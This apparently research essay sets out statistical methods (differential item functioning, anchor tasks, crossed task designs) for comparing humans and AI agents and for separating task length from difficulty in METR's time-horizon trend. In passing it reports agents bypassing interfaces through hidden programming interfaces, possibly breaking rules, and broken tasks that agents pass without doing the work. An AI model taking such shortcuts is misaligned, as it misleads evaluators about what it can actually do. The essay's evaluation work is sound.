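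A large odds ratio can still arise by chance. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) gives the test statistic, which compares the number of humans who succeed with the number expected if humans and agents were equally likely to succeed. In the high band, 65 of the 100 respondents succeed, so we would expect 32.5 of the 50 humans to succeed. In fact 40 do, which gives a statistic of 8.5, well above the usual cutoff of 3.84. If 8 of 10 humans and 5 of 10 agents succeeded, the odds ratio would still be 4, but the statistic would be only 0.8.

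#### Logistic regression

The Mantel–Haenszel test can miss non-uniform DIF, because opposite gaps in different bands cancel out. Logistic regression handles this by letting the gap depend on the score:

log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

Here R is the respondent's score on the other tasks, and G is 0 for humans and 1 for agents. The analyst first fits the formula with R alone, then adds G, then adds the product RG. If adding G improves the fit significantly, that is evidence of uniform DIF. If adding RG improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform.

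In the example above, β₂ would be about −1.39, the negative logarithm of 4, and β₃ would be zero. If β₂ were −2 and β₃ were 0.2, the task would be harder for agents with scores below 10 and easier for those above 10.

In a large sample, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant, so Zeinfeld and colleagues also require the group terms to raise McFadden's R², a measure of fit, by at least 0.035.

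#### The IRT likelihood ratio

The third test replaces the score with an ability estimated by item response theory:

1. Fit an IRT model in which every task has the same difficulty and discrimination for humans and agents. Allow the two groups to differ in average ability.
2. Fit the model again, but let the difficulty and discrimination of the task under test differ between the groups. The anchor tasks, which the analyst assumes work alike in both groups, keep them on one scale.
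3. Calculate G² = 2(ln L₂ − ln L₁), where L₁ and L₂ are the likelihoods of the data under the first and second fits.

The usual cutoff for G² is 5.99 when both difficulty and discrimination may differ, or 3.84 in a Rasch model, where only difficulty can. If all 100 respondents in the high band had exactly the same known ability, G² would be 10.1. In the Rasch model, the task's difficulty would be 1.39 units higher for agents, again −3.26 on the delta scale.

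A related method, Lord's test, estimates each item's difficulty separately in each group, puts the estimates on a common scale and checks whether they are equal. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) uses it to look for DIF by race and gender in a test for students.

IRT methods suit data like METR's better than raw scores do, because METR's baseliners attempt different tasks. But the sets of tasks must overlap enough, and the analyst must know which attempts came from the same person. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for that information.

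### When a task takes one group unusually long

Groups can also differ in how long they take on a task. In the lognormal time model, a task functions differently in time if its time intensity is higher for agents than for humans after the model accounts for the groups' general speeds.

Suppose agents work five times as fast as people on most tasks. A task that takes people an hour should take agents 12 minutes. If it takes them 36 minutes, its time intensity is higher for agents by ln 3, or about 1.1.

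The extra time need not come from greater difficulty. A task might involve 20 minutes of work and a test program that runs for two hours. A person needs 140 minutes, so an agent that is five times as fast should need 28. But the agent can speed up only the work, which takes it 4 minutes. With the two-hour wait, it needs 124 minutes, more than four times the prediction. Measuring the agent's time in tokens would remove most of this discrepancy, because waiting uses few tokens.

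The test resembles logistic regression, except that the analyst predicts the logarithm of the time from the respondent's speed on other tasks and from whether the respondent is an agent or a human. Failed attempts again need separate treatment. Nobody appears to have published such a test for agents and humans on long tasks.

### Why matching needs anchor tasks

All these tests assume that some tasks measure humans and agents on the same scale. The ability scale has no natural zero, so an analyst who sees agents do worse on a task must decide whether agents are less able or the task is harder for them.

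The table shows four invented tasks. The gap is the average human's log-odds of success minus the average agent's.

| Task | Gap | Extra difficulty for agents if A and B are anchors | Extra difficulty for agents if C and D are anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If A and B are the anchors, humans and agents are equally able on average, and C and D are harder for agents. If C and D are the anchors instead, humans are two units more able, and A and B are easier for agents. Both accounts fit the data equally well, and more attempts at the same four tasks would not show which is right. The data show only that C and D are harder relative to A and B for agents than for humans.

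An analyst who does not choose anchors still relies on some implicitly. *Item Response Theory* (2021) points out that the Mantel–Haenszel test assumes every task except the one being tested is free of DIF. If that assumption is false, the results for tasks without DIF can be wrong too. Suppose three of ten tasks are two units harder for agents, and the analyst aligns the two groups on the average difficulty of all ten. The three tasks will look only 1.4 units harder for agents, and the other seven, which have no DIF, will look 0.6 units easier.

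A common remedy is to remove the tasks that show DIF from the anchors and repeat the test until the set of anchors stops changing. This works if most tasks are as hard for agents as for equally able humans. If six of the ten tasks were two units harder for agents, the procedure could end with those six as anchors and the other four flagged as easier for agents. If every task differed between the groups by a different amount, no choice of anchors would give a common scale.

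An analyst could instead choose anchors by their content, for example text-only tasks with complete instructions, on the theory that agents mainly struggle with vision. But this assumes part of what the test is meant to find out. If agents had seen many such text tasks in training, the anchors would overstate their ability, and visual tasks would look harder for agents than they are.

Fixing every task's difficulty at its human value avoids having to choose anchors, but it uses all the tasks as anchors. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) did this with 14 survey questions about digital skills. It estimated the questions' difficulties from the answers of 6,245 Korean adults, then scored an AI system that answered as 1,300 invented people. The system's average score was 2.4 units above the human average for computers and 0.85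 units above it for mobile devices.

When Song and Hong estimated difficulties from the system's answers alone, the questions about scanning for malware were 5.6 and 8.7 units harder than the average question. That is three to four times the whole range of difficulty among humans, which suggests that the questions worked differently for the system than for humans. Although the survey asked people to report their own skills and did not test what the system could do, it shows that an analyst can always calculate a score on a human scale, even when the scale does not fit the AI system.

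*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) avoids anchors by calculating difficulty from the questions rather than from anyone's answers. A question's difficulty then stays the same no matter who answers it, but researchers would still have to show that the calculated difficulty predicts success equally well for humans and AI systems. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers should build new tests for AI systems or recalibrate human ones. Recalibration gives better estimates of difficulty for agents, but it cannot by itself put agents and humans on a common scale.

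### Few human attempts and an unrepresentative set of agents

With about four people per task, as in METR's suite, an analyst could detect only a very large difference. If three of four people succeed, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval for their odds that extends almost tenfold in either direction. The odds ratio would therefore be very uncertain even if the agents' chances were known exactly. On a task that half of the people complete, an analyst would need about 65 people of similar ability to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference in odds. The international school survey PISA needs between 250 and 750 respondents per question in each country, according to *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024).

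Larger studies can have the same problem. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people who worked first alone and then with an AI system. Only 2,072 of those answers came from people working alone, or about five for each of the 396 questions.

Testing many tasks also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, an analyst who tested all 228 of METR's tasks would expect to flag about 11 for DIF even if none had it.

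Running one agent many times costs little, but it does not replace testing a varied group of agents. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, explain that repeated runs reduce the noise in an AI system's results without adding an independent respondent. The available systems are also not a random sample from any fixed population, because companies keep changing what they build. A task that is harder for today's agents than for equally able humans may no longer be harder after one change in training.

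Agents may not form a single group. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) warns that the same question may mean different things to AI systems with different designs. If a task is harder than expected for half of the agents and easier than expected for the rest, comparing all agents with humans could show no DIF.

Finally, the agents and humans must overlap in ability. If the best agents score higher than every human, the analyst has nobody to match them with, so DIF tests cannot show whether a task is harder for those agents than for equally able people.

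### Chatbots compared with students

Zeinfeld and colleagues believe their study is the first to use DIF on chatbots' test results. They used two multiple-choice tests, both with pictures and formulas: a chemistry test that 931 high school students took, and the quantitative part of a university entrance exam with more than 4,800 candidates. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took each test 20 times. Each time, the chatbot received the whole test as a file and returned a list of answers.

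The researchers matched respondents by their scores on the other questions and left out humans in score ranges that no chatbot reached. The table shows how many questions showed DIF under each method.

| Test | Questions | Mantel–Haenszel | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 22 | 17 | 10 (4 easier for chatbots, 6 harder) |
| Entrance exam | 40 | 29 | 10 (6 easier for chatbots, 4 harder) |

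Zeinfeld and colleagues measured false alarms by replacing the chatbots with randomly chosen humans 50 times and repeating both tests each time. Logistic regression produced no false alarms on the entrance exam, and most of its false alarms on the chemistry test came from three questions that were only weakly correlated with the rest of the test. They therefore recommend logistic regression for questions whose correlation with the rest of the test is at least 0.2.

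They consider Mantel–Haenszel too noisy because it raised at least one false alarm on most questions, but false alarms made up only 3.4% of the checks on the entrance exam and 2.5% on the chemistry test, less than the 5% that the significance level allows. In the published tables, the two methods show opposite directions of DIF for all 20 questions on which both found it, which suggests that the Mantel–Haenszel labels are reversed. For example, 66% of students and 24% of chatbot runs answered chemistry question 22 correctly, but the Mantel–Haenszel table lists it as an advantage for chatbots.

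The check with random humans also misses an important source of false alarms, because those humans answered independently, whereas 20 runs of the same chatbot resemble one another. If runs of the same chatbot had a correlation of 0.5, the 120 runs would contain about as much information as 11 independent respondents. The exact list of questions with DIF is therefore less certain than the significance tests imply, although some of the gaps are very large.

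Two chemistry experts then examined the questions and concluded that chatbots did better than equally able students where students tend to hold a misconception, such as the idea that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. Chatbots did worse on diagrams that leave out the water molecules in a solution, and on a question that required them to notice what follows from measuring two gas volumes "under the same conditions".

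The experts' explanation about diagrams fits the wider evidence that AI systems had weak perception. Their suggestion that chatbots struggle with long calculations is less convincing, because one question that was easier for chatbots also required tracking a solution through several steps. The experts knew which group each question favoured. They also did not examine questions without DIF, so they could not check whether the same features were common in those questions.

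### Comparisons between AI systems

DIF tests can also compare AI systems from different developers. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) applied them to HarmBench, which tests whether AI systems refuse harmful requests. The study used the results of 81 systems on 398 requests and compared 21 systems from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. To limit false alarms, the researchers simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF and set the cutoff so that only 5% of these produced any.

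Stewart and colleagues first matched the systems by their overall tendency to refuse. The Mantel–Haenszel test then found DIF on 13 requests, and logistic regression found it on 17. When they instead matched the systems separately within three types of request (direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text), Mantel–Haenszel still found DIF on only one request and logistic regression on two.

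The likely reason is that the overall score combines several traits. Whether a system reproduces a copyrighted text depends partly on whether it memorized the text, which has little to do with its willingness to help with a crime. Two systems can have the same overall score but differ in both traits. A statistical model with three separate traits also predicted withheld results better than one with a single trait.

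Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the narrower matching may also hide real differences between developers. If every copyright request were harder by the same amount for one developer's systems, those systems would get lower copyright scores, and matching by these scores would remove the difference. The same would happen with a visual test on which every task is harder for agents than for people by the same amount.

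The study also shows that groups can have very different average scores without DIF. Systems available only through their developers averaged 0.776, compared with 0.507 for systems that anyone can download. No request showed DIF between these groups, even when the researchers matched systems by overall score.

DIF can be much more common when the questions change. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares AI systems' answers to the same questions in English and in other languages. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48.3% of the questions showed DIF. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, 31.8% did. The average shift in difficulty across both benchmarks would change a 50% chance of success by about 22 percentage points.

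In Swahili and Telugu, 63% of the MGSM questions showed DIF. A method that assumes most questions work alike would be unreliable there, even though the respondents are all AI systems and the mathematics is the same. Humans and agents probably differ more than that, so an analyst cannot assume that most long tasks work alike for both.

Similar problems occur outside tests of ability. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had AI systems fill in a 44-question personality questionnaire on behalf of particular people. In comparisons between pairs of systems, roughly 15 to 22 of the questions differed significantly in how strongly they reflected the personality traits.

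### When DIF is a flaw and when it is the finding

DIF shows that a task works differently for two groups, but not whether the task should be changed. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 questions in US school tests. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to small topics that the test designers had included on purpose. Removing questions on those topics would make the groups look more alike but also leave out part of the subject.

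For agents too, DIF is a flaw if it comes from something other than the ability the task should measure. A scoring program that rejects correct work because of its file format could make a task needlessly harder for agents. If an agent's training data contain the solution, the task becomes easier for it, but its success doesn't show that it could do a similar new task. Zeinfeld and colleagues suggest that this may explain the very high scores of the newer chatbots.

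The moving pop-up in *OSWorld 2.0* belongs in a test of whether agents can do office work, because agents have to deal with pop-ups on real websites, but it is a flaw when the task is used to measure how well agents plan a trip.

DIF in agents' favour needs the same judgement. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface on about a third of the tasks, for example by using hidden programming interfaces. Bypassing the interface is a real advantage if an employer would accept the shortcut. If the shortcut breaks a rule that human workers have to follow, the agent has completed an easier task than they did.

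Removing every task with DIF would defeat the purpose of comparing humans with agents, because it would leave only tasks that are equally hard for equally able members of both groups. Analysts can instead estimate ability from the anchor tasks and report the other tasks separately, as strengths or weaknesses of agents. To find out what causes a weakness, they have to change the suspected feature and test both groups again. If agents did as well as equally able people once the pop-up stopped moving, the movement would be the cause.

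## Designing tasks that separate length from difficulty

Length and difficulty rise together in existing suites, so when an agent fails more of the longer tasks, either property could be the reason. To find out which, researchers need to change one while holding the other fixed. For example, a researcher who suspects that a moving pop-up defeats agents can stop it from moving and test again.

### How many tasks the correlation costs

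An analyst can try to separate the two with a regression across tasks:

agent difficulty = w₀ + w₁ × length + w₂ × human difficulty + error

Length here is the logarithm of human time. How precisely the analyst can estimate its effect depends on r, the correlation between length and human difficulty:

variance of the estimate of w₁ = s² / (n × v × (1 − r²))

Here n is the number of tasks, v is the variance of length across them, and s² is the variance of the error. The factor 1 − r² is the share of the variance in length that human difficulty does not predict, and only that share can be used to estimate the effect of length by itself.

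If length and difficulty have a correlation of 0.9, the share of variation in length that difficulty doesn't explain is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The analyst then needs 1/0.19, or about 5.3, times as many tasks as if the two were unrelated. A study that would otherwise need 40 tasks would need about 210, nearly as many as the 228 in METR's whole suite. At a correlation of 0.65, as in the arithmetic test for US military recruits, the analyst needs only 1.7 times as many.

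Testing more agents does not solve the problem of separating length from difficulty, because the sample size is the number of tasks. Noisy human completion times make the separation harder. If the analyst measures difficulty well and length badly, the estimated effect of difficulty will include part of the effect of length.

### A crossed design

A designer can avoid the problem by building tasks of all four kinds in equal numbers, which brings the correlation down to zero.

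| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Short (15 minutes) | Correct a setting that the error message names | Spot the flaw in a short encryption routine |
| Long (4 hours) | Upgrade a database through 16 versions, with a complete manual | Trace wrong totals in an unfamiliar accounting system to their source |

Suppose an agent completes 95% of the short, easy tasks, 82% of the long, easy ones, 62% of the short, hard ones and 27% of the long, hard ones. The extra length lowers its log-odds of success by 1.5, and the extra difficulty by 2.5. In a suite with only short, easy tasks and long, hard ones, its success rate would fall from 95% to 27% as tasks get longer. Under METR's formula, the whole fall would count as an effect of length, and the predicted chance of success on the database upgrade would be 27% instead of 82%.

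Benchmarks are most likely to lack long, easy tasks. In his note for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that METR's benchmark designers, like most, mainly make tasks that AI systems can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. This keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but it excludes long tasks that agents can already do easily. In a crossed design, the designer has to choose tasks without looking at agents' results.

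The designer also has to decide whether a "long and hard" task should have one hard step or many. Suppose an agent gets an easy step right 99% of the time and a hard one 80% of the time. It completes a chain of 15 easy steps and one hard step 69% of the time, but a chain of 16 hard steps only 3% of the time. A study that mixed these two kinds of task would get an average that describes neither.

Two task lengths are enough to estimate the average effect of length, but detecting a flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes requires at least one more length in between.

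### Ways of making a task longer or harder

#### Chaining separate subtasks

The simplest way to make a long task is to combine several short ones and require the agent to get them all right. The designer can measure each subtask's difficulty by giving it to the agent on its own. If the subtasks are independent, the chance of completing the long task should be the product of the separate chances, and any shortfall from that product is an effect of length.

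A chain of independent subtasks is not a long task by METR's definition, since several people could share the work. An agent could also start each subtask afresh and never have to handle a long history. Making each subtask use the result of the previous one prevents this, but then one early mistake spoils every later subtask. Researchers can see how much of the failure comes from such mistakes by starting some runs halfway through with a correct intermediate result.

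Every added step is another chance to fail. To complete a chain of 16 steps 90% of the time, people must get each step right 99.3% of the time. Long, easy tasks therefore need either extremely easy steps or a way to notice and correct mistakes, such as a test after each database upgrade.

#### Repeating one step

Repetition keeps the difficulty of the steps constant, but it allows shortcuts. A person or an agent who can program may write a loop that performs all 16 upgrades, which makes the task short. Varying the details of each step makes such a loop harder to write.

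People also get faster with practice, so 16 repetitions of a 15-minute step may take much less than 4 hours. Failures are not independent, because someone who misunderstands the step will get it wrong every time. The success rate then falls more slowly with length than the product rule predicts, which makes length look less harmful than it would be in varied work.

#### Making a step harder at the same length

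A designer can make a task harder by removing a helpful error message or replacing a common programming library with an obscure one. People will usually take longer too, so the designer has to cut routine work elsewhere to keep the task the same length, then time people on the new version. A change that makes a task harder for people may not make it harder for agents. In METR's document search, vaguer names doubled the human time but raised an agent's success rate.

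Because human times come only from people who succeed, the designer also needs equally skilled people to attempt both versions.

#### Time that is not work

The time people take on short tasks often includes a lot of overhead. Witkin's critique in *Transformer* points out that METR's staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A 10-minute task may therefore contain 2.5 to 7.5 minutes of actual work. This could be one reason why difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, although nobody has tested it. Using a practice task to teach people how to submit, and recording reading time separately, would remove most of this overhead from the measured time.

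### What to record

The statistical models in the earlier sections need more than one human time per task and one success rate per agent.

| Record | What it separates | METR's 228-task suite |
|---|---|---|
| Failed human attempts, with their times and the reason for stopping | Slow people from people who can't do the task | Left out of human times |
| Who made each attempt, and results on shared tasks | Hard tasks from weak baseliners | About four attempts per task; few tasks per person |
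| Results at several time limits or budgets | Speed from ability | People mostly stopped at eight hours |
| Repeated agent runs | Chance failures from consistent ones | Six runs per task |
| Results of single steps | Many easy steps from a few hard ones | One pass or fail per run |

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports an eight-hour limit on people's attempts at a task. With this limit, METR can't properly measure any task that usually takes longer. Suppose the median time for a task is 12 hours and people's times vary as much as Barry found. About 30% of people would finish within eight hours, and their times would average about 5 hours. A designer who can't wait longer than eight hours should record that the task's length is unmeasured beyond that point, rather than record it as 5 hours.

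Pay affects these records too. Witkin reports that baseliners on the HCAST tasks earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and for being the fastest, and argues that hourly pay encouraged them to work slowly. The bonuses discouraged this. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone earning $75 an hour would get an extra $150 for succeeding and $300 for being the fastest, compared with $75 for taking another hour. The net effect could be longer or shorter times, but a researcher could measure it by offering a flat fee for some randomly chosen attempts. The contributor's notes describe a clearer conflict of interest. Nobody completed the contributor's task while being timed, so METR relied mainly on the hours a tester reported, and both the tester and the contributor earned more if that number was higher.

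A statistical model with a separate ability and speed for each person can account for the same people attempting several tasks, provided the data show who made each attempt. Witkin's argument that these repeated attempts prevent anyone from calculating valid confidence intervals for the human times is therefore too strong. For HCAST, 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each, so people had few tasks in common. Having everyone attempt the same few tasks first would strongly link their results, much as anchor tasks link the results of humans and agents.

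When a task has a graded score, evaluators can easily record results at several points in time. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from one of two AI systems, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight. A single score at the end would have shown which group did better, but not that the Fable 5 group had been 1.8 times as fast.

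### Topics that cluster at certain lengths

Even a suite with good records can mislead if tasks of different lengths cover different subjects. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay by shash42, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in METR's original suite. The best agents' horizons lay in that range for most of 2025. Judging by the public descriptions of HCAST, most tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems.

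Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed roughly 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours but none of those that take two to four. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and Shash42 suspects that Anthropic had been cautious about training the model in cybersecurity. If so, the sudden drop reflects the topic of the tasks rather than their length. Shash42 also warns that a developer could considerably raise its models' time horizons by training on these few topics, and could do so unintentionally because the topics are commercially valuable. Six tasks are too few to confirm either explanation or to read much into a single agent's position.

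The enlarged suite has not removed the problem. In a note for METR, Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the 34 public tasks lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, to about seven hours. The drop came mainly from the machine learning research problems, which are all public and take about eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of the runs on four of them, up from 0% to 50% for its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Barry thinks the agent is simply good at optimization problems, but that skill still appeared in the measurement as an ability to do longer tasks.

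The remedy is to include every topic at every length and difficulty. For example, a suite with both short and long tasks in cybersecurity and in optimization would let an analyst compare lengths within each topic.

### The realism objection

Witkin's broader objection is that METR's tasks are too artificial to support any conclusions about real work. A program has to be able to score them, they rarely penalize single mistakes, and they involve no other people. Witkin argues that METR should have led with its results for the messier half of the tasks, where no system in the 2025 study succeeded more than 30% of the time. But the messier tasks also tended to be longer, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the failure comes from messiness.

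*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* proposes using tasks that require as much context as ordinary software jobs, and timing people who have that context. METR chose tasks that need little background knowledge and can be done by typing commands, and then timed people who had no such background, whereas most programmers know their own code well.

*Transformer* published Witkin's critique without a comment from METR. Kwa's note from the same month addresses many of the same points without mentioning Witkin. Kwa accepts that the tasks differ from real work and describes a trade-off between realism, variety and cost. Developers can also train agents on anything a program can score, so a scorable test that doesn't overstate real-world ability has to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks. Kwa still stands by the long-run trend on software and research tasks.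 METR adds on its page of current horizons that self-contained tasks are fair to both groups, and that a two-hour task is one a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

Witkin is right that the horizons don't show how soon agents could replace experienced engineers, but the data are still useful for studying length and difficulty, because such a study benefits from holding context constant. Context becomes a problem when longer tasks also need more of it. Witkin suspects that specialists would shorten the long tasks much more than the short ones, which would mean METR's range of lengths is too wide. A task designer can test this by timing newcomers and maintainers on short and long issues from the same codebase.

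### Mislabelled and broken tasks

METR (2026) revised its suite in January, removing 15 of the original 170 tasks and changing 53 others, so the revision affected 40% of them. Some descriptions were confusing, some scoring programs contained errors, and some tasks allowed an agent to pass without doing the work. For 26 tasks, METR changed the human time.

A task looks extremely hard if its scoring program is faulty, and easy if agents can cheat. These errors may not average out across task lengths, because a longer task usually has more parts that can break. Undetected faults could therefore look like an effect of length.

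Faults in short tasks can also distort the longest horizons. When Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve. Barry doesn't say that those tasks were broken, but failures caused by broken tasks would have the same effect.

The requirements for a task set become extreme at high success rates. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could succeed on more than 98% of them, and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero.

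Before using a task, a designer can check that a reference solution passes and that an empty answer fails. The reference solution is essential for long tasks that nobody has completed, because without it the designer can't tell a very hard task from an impossible one.

### What long tasks cost

Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts in METR's 2025 study combined. At $50 to $100 an hour, they would cost $160,000 to $320,000 before bonuses, and specialists may charge much more. The data would still be sparse, because if half of the attempts failed, a quarter of the tasks would have no successful attempt.

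Several cheaper designs keep most of the information:

- **Measuring a random sample.** Experts estimate the length of all fifty tasks, and people attempt only ten, chosen at random. Two attempts at each take 640 hours. By Barry's figures, a single estimate is about half as informative as a single successful attempt, which is good value for a few minutes' work. The danger is that all the estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the attempts succeed, the ten measured tasks would reveal the average error to within about 45%.
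- **Timing stages.** The designer divides each task into eight stages of four hours and gives people a correct starting point for two randomly chosen ones. With two people per stage, fifty tasks take 800 hours. This measures the amount of work and the difficulty of the stages. It misses fatigue and planning across stages, and people need extra time to understand work that they did not begin.
- **Making fewer agent runs.** Because an agent's runs on the same task usually have the same result, cutting them from six to three loses little information and would pay for twice as many tasks.
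- **Using agents alone.** A researcher who only wants to know how length affects agents can build chains from steps that agents have also attempted separately. No human needs to take part, but the results can't show whether agents find the tasks harder than equally able people do.

Choosing tasks from a different field might also help. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Ordinary office work may therefore already include many long, easy tasks and short, hard ones, which a designer could select instead of inventing. But badly measured times can also make the relation between human time and AI success look weak, so the designer would have to time the selected tasks again.

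### A small study

The following study would be large enough to estimate the separate effects of length and difficulty on software tasks.

| Part | Design |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 48: three lengths (15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours), two levels of difficulty and four topics, with two tasks of each kind |
| People | 36, each attempting four shared half-hour tasks and then eight of the 48, assigned at random |
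| Time limit | Three times the expected length |
| Agents | Ten, with three runs per task |
| Records | Every attempt, who made it, when each step was complete and why it ended |

Each long task contains one of the short tasks as a step. Each hard task has exactly one hard step, placed at random, so that "hard" means the same thing at every length. Before the study, two people who take no further part in it try every task to find faults and to check that the hard versions are harder without taking much longer.

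Every task gets six human attempts. These would take about 800 hours, a quarter of what the fifty long tasks would need, assuming that people's times vary as much as those of METR's baseliners and that a quarter of the attempts at hard tasks run out of time. The pilot adds roughly 200 hours. The agents make 1,440 runs in total, about as many as METR needs to test one agent six times on 228 tasks.

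If the difficulty of tasks of the same kind varies for an agent with a standard deviation of 1.5 log-odds, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difficulty effect of 1.2 log-odds, or a difference of 1.5 log-odds between the shortest and longest tasks. Both effects in the earlier example are at least that large. Six people per task are too few to test individual tasks for DIF, but the researchers could pool all 24 hard tasks to check whether the hard step lowers success more for agents than for people.

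The results would also show whether a hard step becomes harder inside a long task. If length only adds independent chances to fail, the success rate on long, hard tasks should equal the rate on long, easy tasks times the rate on short, hard tasks, divided by the rate on short, easy tasks. With the rates in the example, that is 0.82 × 0.62 / 0.95, or 54%. An agent that completes only 27% is doing worse than independent failures would predict, perhaps because the long history distracts it from the hard step. Eight tasks of each kind are too few to establish a gap of that size reliably. A follow-up would need roughly four times as many, though leaving out the one-hour tasks could reduce its cost.

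## What follows for claims about the pace of AI progress

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the time horizon of the best agents was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, METR had put the doubling time at about seven months and the longest horizon at 59 minutes. If the two doubling times measure the same thing, progress is now almost twice as fast.

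METR added tasks because the 228-task suite had become too easy for agents. Since May 2026, its page of current horizons had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the additions include tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, and others that are more open-ended. The 27-hour horizon does not cover work like designing new AI evaluations or scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that agents designed useful, and agents did worse than people at scoring the arguments.

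### How the conversion curve enters the trend

A doubling time depends on how fast agents improve and on how quickly tasks get harder as they get longer. Three quantities determine it:

- G is the growth of ability, measured as the monthly rise in the best agent's log-odds of success on a given task.
- s is the slope of the conversion curve, or how much difficulty rises with each doubling of human time.
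- β is the discrimination, or how much one unit of difficulty lowers the log-odds of success.

A task that is twice as long therefore lowers the log-odds by βs. The best agent gains G each month, so the time it needs to make up for one doubling is

doubling time = βs / G

In METR's suite, doubling a task's length lowers an agent's log-odds of success by about 0.6 on average. If agents' log-odds on each task rise by 0.075 a month, the doubling time of their time horizon is 0.6 / 0.075, or 8 months. Suppose agents then reach a range of lengths where each doubling lowers the log-odds by only a quarter as much, 0.15. The doubling time falls to 2 months, but agents are not improving any faster, because their odds of success on any single task still rise by about 8% a month.

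The same formula allows two explanations of METR's figures. If the slope has stayed at 0.6, a fall in the horizon's doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 means that the odds of success on a given task used to grow 2.8-fold a year and now grow 7.4-fold. If ability has kept growing at the same rate, the curve must have become about half as steep. Horizons and release dates alone are not enough to determine which happened.

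METR's graph is less sensitive to local bends in the curve than the example suggests. METR fits a straight line, which replaces the different slopes at different task lengths with one average slope. This is why the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes didn't appear as a burst of progress when agents passed through it, and why the published horizons follow rescaled ability so closely. But the average slope depends on which tasks are in the suite, so changing the tasks can change the doubling time.

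METR's update also includes a capability index, the MCI. An index estimated only from agents' successes would not depend on the conversion curve. If such an index accelerated as much as the horizons did, a flatter curve could not explain the acceleration.

### Could new tasks have produced the faster trend?

Adding long but easy tasks makes the curve flatter. Suppose difficulty in the original suite rises by one unit with each doubling of task length beyond one hour, and a designer then replaces half of the tasks at every length with routine ones no harder than a one-hour task. An agent with a 4-hour horizon on the original suite has a 16-hour horizon on the new one, because it completes most of the routine 16-hour tasks and few of the others, so its average success rate at that length is 50%. If the horizon doubled every 8 months on the original suite, it doubles every 4 months on the new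 one.

If routine tasks make up more than half of the suite, an agent may have no horizon. For example, if 60% of the tasks are routine and an agent completes 90% of those, it succeeds at least 54% of the time at every length, so its success rate never falls to 50%.

A new suite can also distort the trend by shifting all horizons at once. Suppose the true doubling time is 7 months and a new suite makes every horizon 1.5 times as long. If an analyst compares an old agent's result on the old suite with the result of an agent released eight months later on the new one, the doubling time will appear to be 4.6 months. Testing the old agents on the new tasks removes this error.

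The faster trend is older than METR's newest tasks, which is a reason to doubt that those tasks created the 3.6-month figure. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time on METR's original suite at around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. After METR revised the suite in January 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, which is also one doubling every 3.6 months.

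Part of the increase coincided with the January revision, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. If Greenblatt's estimate for 2025 is right, about three fifths of the speedup from the historical rate to the present one had already appeared on the original suite. But that estimate covers less than eight months and fewer than two doublings, so the share is very uncertain.

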